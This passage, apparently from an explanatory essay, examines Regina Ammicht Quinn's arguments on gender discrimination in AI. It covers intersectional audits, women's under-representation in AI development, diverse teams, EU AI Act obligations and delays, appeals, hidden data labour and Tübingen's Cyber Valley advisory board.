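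Mirsch and colleagues also criticise examining one characteristic at a time. They compare this to an American lawsuit, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women argued that the company had hired no Black women before 1964. The company had employed white women and Black men, and the court would not accept a claim that combined sex and race. An audit that compares women with men, and then Black people with white people, can likewise miss discrimination against Black women.

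Some researchers therefore audit combined groups, such as Black women. This would have exposed the pattern at General Motors, but the groups quickly become small. If the 50 or so cardiovascular cases expected among migrants in Lifelines were split evenly by sex and then by education, each group would have only about a dozen. Taking combinations into account also does not make a system fair. The AMS model used one, being a woman with care duties, to lower mothers' scores.

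Mirsch and colleagues object that such subgroup checks leave out the social structures that produce the disadvantage. They propose ten guidelines for a "substantive" approach, building on work by the scholar Green. Under these guidelines, developers would, among other things, question whether their system is neutral, think about how they use characteristics such as sex, and include people who face several disadvantages at once. Sometimes it may be right not to use a system at all.

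This comes close to what Ammicht Quinn wants, and it would have forced the AMS to defend its spending rule as well as its statistics. But the guidelines are deliberately not a checklist, so it is hard to show that a developer has broken them, whereas a journalist or judge can point to an unequal error rate. In the invented example, an auditor would need the flag rates to see that something was wrong, and then someone who knew how the welfare office kept its records to find out what.

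## What she demands of those who build and regulate AI

Someone who has dealt with a welfare office is more likely to notice a flaw in its records than someone who has not. Ammicht Quinn thinks there is a structural gap in AI development, where developers lack much of this kind of experience because so few of the people who research, build and fund AI are women or belong to minorities.

### Why so few women build AI

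From the 1940s to the 1960s, programming was women's work. A photograph in Ammicht Quinn's 2024 slides shows Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman wiring a new program into ENIAC, an early American computer, around 1946. In her interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Ammicht Quinn recalled an argument from the time that women were suited to programming because they could design knitting patterns. The job had little status, and the people who built the machines became famous instead. She concludes that today's shortage of women in the field has little to do with DNA or talent and comes from a social history that nobody has yet traced in detail.

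The history shows that women can program, but it doesn't explain why they became scarce once the job was prestigious. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), which Ammicht Quinn quotes, says that the number of women and people of colour fell while the technology industry was becoming a centre of wealth and power. But the timing alone doesn't show that anyone pushed women out.

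In 2024 she still used the World Economic Forum's figures for 2018, which put women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide and 16% in Germany. The Forum's 2023 report put the worldwide share at about 30%, only some four percentage points higher than in 2016. That implies a share of about 26% in 2016, which is higher than the Forum's earlier figure for 2018. The Forum therefore presumably changed its method, which would explain much of the apparent rise from 22% to 30%.

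Company figures are newer but cover more than AI. Memba Aguado (2026), in *Objektive Künstliche Intelligenz als Mythos*, collected them from the firms' own reports. At Meta in 2022, women held 25.8% of technology-related positions and Black employees held 2.4%. At Amazon in 2024, women held 33% of corporate positions and Black employees held 9.3%. Women made up 34% of Google's staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024, and Black employees made up 4.1%. West and colleagues had reported that women were 10% of Google's AI research staff, but the two Google figures count different jobs, so the difference between them is not evidence of progress.

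People usually treat the gap as a "pipeline" problem and try to get more girls into computing early. In her 2023 statement for Meinungsbarometer.info, Ammicht Quinn said such programmes were worthwhile but had mediocre results, because the pipeline leaks. When women drop out, it looks like their own fault, and nobody examines the workplaces they left or considers less common routes into the field. West and colleagues also found no substantial progress after decades of pipeline studies, and blamed problems including harassment, unfair pay and exclusionary hiring. They called on employers to publish pay by race and gender, recruit beyond elite universities and tie executives' rewards to hiring and keeping under-represented staff.

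Ammicht Quinn's main evidence for the leak is weak. In her 2024 slides, she states without a source that about 50% of women leave the field after 10 to 15 years. The figure resembles one in *The Athena Factor*, a 2008 study by Sylvia Ann Hewlett and colleagues, which found that 52% of highly qualified women in science, engineering and technology companies eventually quit their jobs. If this is her source, the figure predates the current AI industry and describes a much wider group. It also needs a comparison with men, because if half of them leave too, the problem is a different one.

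Some researchers think women's preferences explain much of the gap. UNESCO's "AI paradox", which Ammicht Quinn's own slides cite, seems to support them. It holds that the countries with the most gender equality are among those with the lowest share of women in information technology. If discrimination were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. In 2018 the psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary described a similar "gender-equality paradox" for science and engineering degrees. They suggested that students in richer, more equal countries are freer to follow their interests, while those elsewhere need the secure income. Sarah Richardson and colleagues answered in 2020 that the pattern depended heavily on how equality and women's share were measured. The national figures on Ammicht Quinn's slide are also mixed. India, at 22%, was ahead of Germany, but Brazil and Mexico, at 14% and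 15%, were behind it.

Even if the paradox holds up, it would not settle the matter, because a country can have equal laws and schools while its teenagers still think of computing as a boys' subject. Preferences also explain why women never enter the field better than they explain why a woman who chose it leaves after ten years. Ammicht Quinn lists poor promotion prospects, unequal pay and inflexible work among the reasons women leave. Inflexible work could involve both preference and unfair treatment, since a mother may want shorter hours and her employer may punish her for it. We would learn more from comparing how often women and men leave the same employers, and how often women leave other demanding professions, than from another ranking of countries.

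### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

Ammicht Quinn says that women should help to shape a technology that shapes society, and this holds whether or not their presence improves the product. She also calls diversity in development departments an important tool against discrimination. This second claim is about results, and Memba Aguado makes it too. West and colleagues describe bias in the workforce and bias in the systems as two versions of the same problem.

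Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). About 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives and whether they received reminders or technical advice about bias. They examined 8.2 million predictions for about 20,000 people whose actual performance they knew. Most of the bias came from biased training data. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who did well on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

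They did find one advantage of a mixed group. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions across groups made the predictions more accurate. If one program rates a person 10 points too high and another rates the same person 6 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high. If both programs rate the person 10 points too high, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

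The experiment is several years old and tested small prediction programs, not chatbots. More importantly, each engineer worked alone on a task set by the researchers. A diverse team might help most before the task is set, by asking why an employment office wants to score mothers at all, and the experiment could not detect that. Its results are still evidence against expecting software to become fair just because a few women are hired.

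In her 2024 talk, Ammicht Quinn cautioned that people should consider the context, should not assume that a person speaks for the group others assign them to, and should not shift the burden of creating justice onto those who suffer discrimination. Context matters because a company could reach equal numbers of women and men by hiring women to label data while men decide what to build. A well-paid female engineer may know no more than her male colleagues about being an unemployed mother. If her employer also expects her to catch every bias, she has extra work that they don't.

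### Professional ethics, audits and the AI Act

Ammicht Quinn also wants a professional ethics for computer scientists. In the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, she said that two research movements, on discrimination-aware data mining and on fairness in machine learning, had already started it. These movements mostly produce technical methods, but engineers also need to know what to do when an employer ignores a failed test. Unlike doctors, programmers have no licence to practise that they could lose for breaking professional rules.

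In a November 2020 interview, published in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021), Ammicht Quinn and her colleague Jessica Heesen noted that everyone calls fairness good, but not everyone wants to pursue it when it is difficult or costly.

They therefore wanted systems that could do serious harm to be tested against set standards, possibly by independent authorities. The tests should also consider whether users can choose a different system. They rejected a general inspection like the one for German cars, because an AI system has to be judged in the setting where it is used. A program that sorts holiday photos by face needs less scrutiny than one that can lock a driver out of his job.

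The EU's AI Act follows the same idea. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential public services. A jobseeker score like Austria's would probably count as high-risk. The companies or agencies that develop these systems, or have them developed, must manage risks throughout the system's life and look for, prevent and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

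But these duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them days before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected.

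When the duties take effect, they will fall short of what she asked for. She wanted "controls by public authorities", but for most stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, and authorities can step in later. The checks will also depend on the standards. If these require only equal error rates, a system could pass despite the kind of indirect discrimination that she says engineers miss.

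The amendment also weakened a duty related to her call for everyone who works on AI to be more aware of discrimination. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, and no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Lawmakers went further on sexual deepfakes. Ammicht Quinn's 2024 slides cited a 2019 report that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, many using the faces of well-known women. The amended Act bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban was to take effect on 2 December 2026.

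### Testing for bias without exposing people

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, that developers need to compare groups. Article 4a of the EU AI Act now allows developers to use it to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must disguise identities, control access, document why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

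This is a practical answer to the paradox of exposure, since it allows people to be counted for a purpose that helps them and limits what can happen to the data afterwards. However, while developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, the article expressly creates no such obligation for the other developers and users it covers. It also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties or letting them see it. This protects a trans person or a migrant from a leak, but it may stop an independent auditor from repeating the test.

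The rule matters less for some of Ammicht Quinn's examples, because the specially protected data include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, income or postcode. A company therefore can't cite the rule as its reason for never checking whether its software disadvantages women.

### Appeals and German law

Ammicht Quinn wants "regulated, transparent and easily accessible channels" for appealing against decisions made with AI. Lawmakers would have to create a right to appeal, and the office or company using the system would have to give reasons that a person could challenge. But people often don't know that a system has treated them differently from others, because a woman who receives a rejection letter, for example, doesn't see the letters sent to men.

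Memba Aguado, drawing on a 2023 legal opinion for the federal anti-discrimination agency, writes that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has no specific provisions for discrimination by digital systems and that enforcement is inadequate. The opacity of these systems makes it even harder for victims to assert their rights. She suggests extending the law to discriminatory practices by state authorities, which would matter for any German counterpart of the Austrian jobseeker score.

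EU law fills only part of the gap. Its equality directives cover discrimination based on sex and ethnic origin in access to goods and services, but outside employment they don't protect people on grounds of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. A separate law requires only online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias before selling them, so Memba Aguado goes too far in writing that the Act's risk checks permit no preventive measures. Her criticism is fair for systems that aren't classed as high-risk.

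She also describes a Dutch benefits scandal that shows why individual appeals are not enough. A system linked dual nationality, among other things, with fraud, and the authorities told about 20,000 families to pay back several years of child benefits. Most had what Dutch statisticians call a non-Western migration background. A family appealing alone could at best show that its own claim was honest. Seeing the pattern required comparing thousands of cases, which is a job for a regulator or an association that can sue on behalf of many people.

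### Hidden work

Ammicht Quinn's least developed demand concerns people whose work is not visible in the finished product. In the 2023 statement, she described the monotonous, underpaid work of labelling data and removing violent material from them, which the scholar Lilly Irani calls human-fuelled automation. She also wants supply chains disclosed, including the mining of rare earths by children and in war zones, and AI's ecological footprint measured.

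She connects this with the history of women. People long treated housework as invisible, and they associated women with bodies and matter and men with minds. AI is likewise thought of as immaterial and clean, which hides the labour and mining it depends on. The comparison explains why a scholar of gender would notice the problem, but it leaves open who has to fix it.

Disclosure is also a modest remedy, because a company can publish a list of its contractors without raising their wages, and a contractor can hire another contractor who is not on the list. West and colleagues go further by asking AI companies to include contract workers, temporary staff and suppliers in their equal pay goals. The AI Act's rules on bias protect people assessed by an AI system, but not the underpaid workers who label its data.

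### Does regulation slow innovation?

Companies often object that such rules cost money and leave Europe behind the United States and China. In the 2020 interview, Ammicht Quinn and Heesen replied that strong regulation could be a competitive advantage and improve the balance between politics, citizens and business. They pointed to the EU's data protection regulation, which other countries have imitated, and hoped that Europe could offer an alternative to commercially driven, near-monopoly American services.

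Imitation shows that a law has influence, but not that European companies profit from it. Other contributors to the debate were more cautious. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, wanted strict liability for high-risk systems but warned against more paperwork. Antonio Krüger, who runs the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, agreed that Europe should set an example, but he thought existing liability law was sufficient and saw no reason to inspect a program that recommends books.

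The postponement of the AI Act gives the critics some support, because the EU admitted that the burden was heavier than expected. But the EU blamed missing standards and authorities. That is an argument for finishing the standards, since companies cannot prepare to meet ones that don't exist yet. Ammicht Quinn's case for rules also doesn't depend on their making anyone richer, just as a ban on lead paint would be worth having even if it cost the paint industry money.

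### The Cyber Valley advisory board

Ammicht Quinn also wants AI to become an interdisciplinary field that includes the humanities and social sciences. She has had a chance to try this at Cyber Valley, a research partnership founded in 2016 between the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, the Max Planck Society and companies including Amazon, BMW and Bosch. Some people in Tübingen opposed it. Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018), a local group opposed to militarisation, drew attention to Amazon's plan to build an AI development centre there. In July 2018 an alliance of activists held a rally "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge", according to Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*.

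That November, protesters occupied a university lecture hall for several days. In Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), Ammicht Quinn remembers them as polite people who played chess in the afternoon and moved their sleeping bags aside for an event in her lecture series on "Discrimination by Algorithms". She says they had only general concerns and no concrete demands, though she also cites a fairly concrete one, their slogan "Amazon not in Tübingen!" They also feared rising rents and wanted openness about possible weapons research.

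Cyber Valley responded in 2019 with a Public Advisory Board, whose ten members included a philosopher of technology, the founder of a company that studies bee deaths and a student from the climate movement. The board elected Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson on 13 November 2019, according to the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Regina Ammicht Quinn elected Spokesperson of the Advisory Board* (2019). Its task was to review research proposals for likely social consequences and hidden assumptions before a separate committee decided on funding. The industrial partners provided the fund of €5 million over four years. They could not specify projects, but they had seats on the funding committee, where academics held the majority.

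Members could read every application, attend the committee's meetings, ask questions and voice concerns, but they could not stop a project. The board describes itself, in a text published by Cyber Valley, as having "neither the mandate nor the authority and usually not the interest" to prevent research. It also had no say over Amazon's building, the rents or research paid for from other sources, so it could not act on most of what had angered the protesters. Informationsstelle Militarisierung kept up its criticism and turned to links between Tübingen research and American intelligence agencies in *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste* (2020).

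There is little evidence of what the board achieved. At its second meeting, it recommended that researchers consider possible applications and their social impact early on. In March 2020, after the third meeting, its new deputy spokesperson, Ulrich Hemel, said that researchers' ethical sensitivity had already "developed enormously" (Cyber Valley, 2020). But Hemel was praising his own board, which had existed for about half a year. Ammicht Quinn gave a more modest account in 2026, saying the board saw its role as pointing out that digital research needs more disciplines, not as moral control. She mentions no project that the board changed.

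She now describes reviewing proposals as one of the board's "initial responsibilities". Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* lists six members, with Ammicht Quinn still as spokesperson. It gives the board's task as raising awareness and advising, and does not mention proposals.

Stanford University chose a stricter arrangement, in which researchers could not receive money from a major AI funding programme until they had completed an ethics review. *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes the panel, which reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Such a panel has some power even if it rejects no one, because researchers who want the grant have to answer its questions. The Tübingen board could also ask questions, but it had to rely on the researchers and the funding committee to take them seriously.
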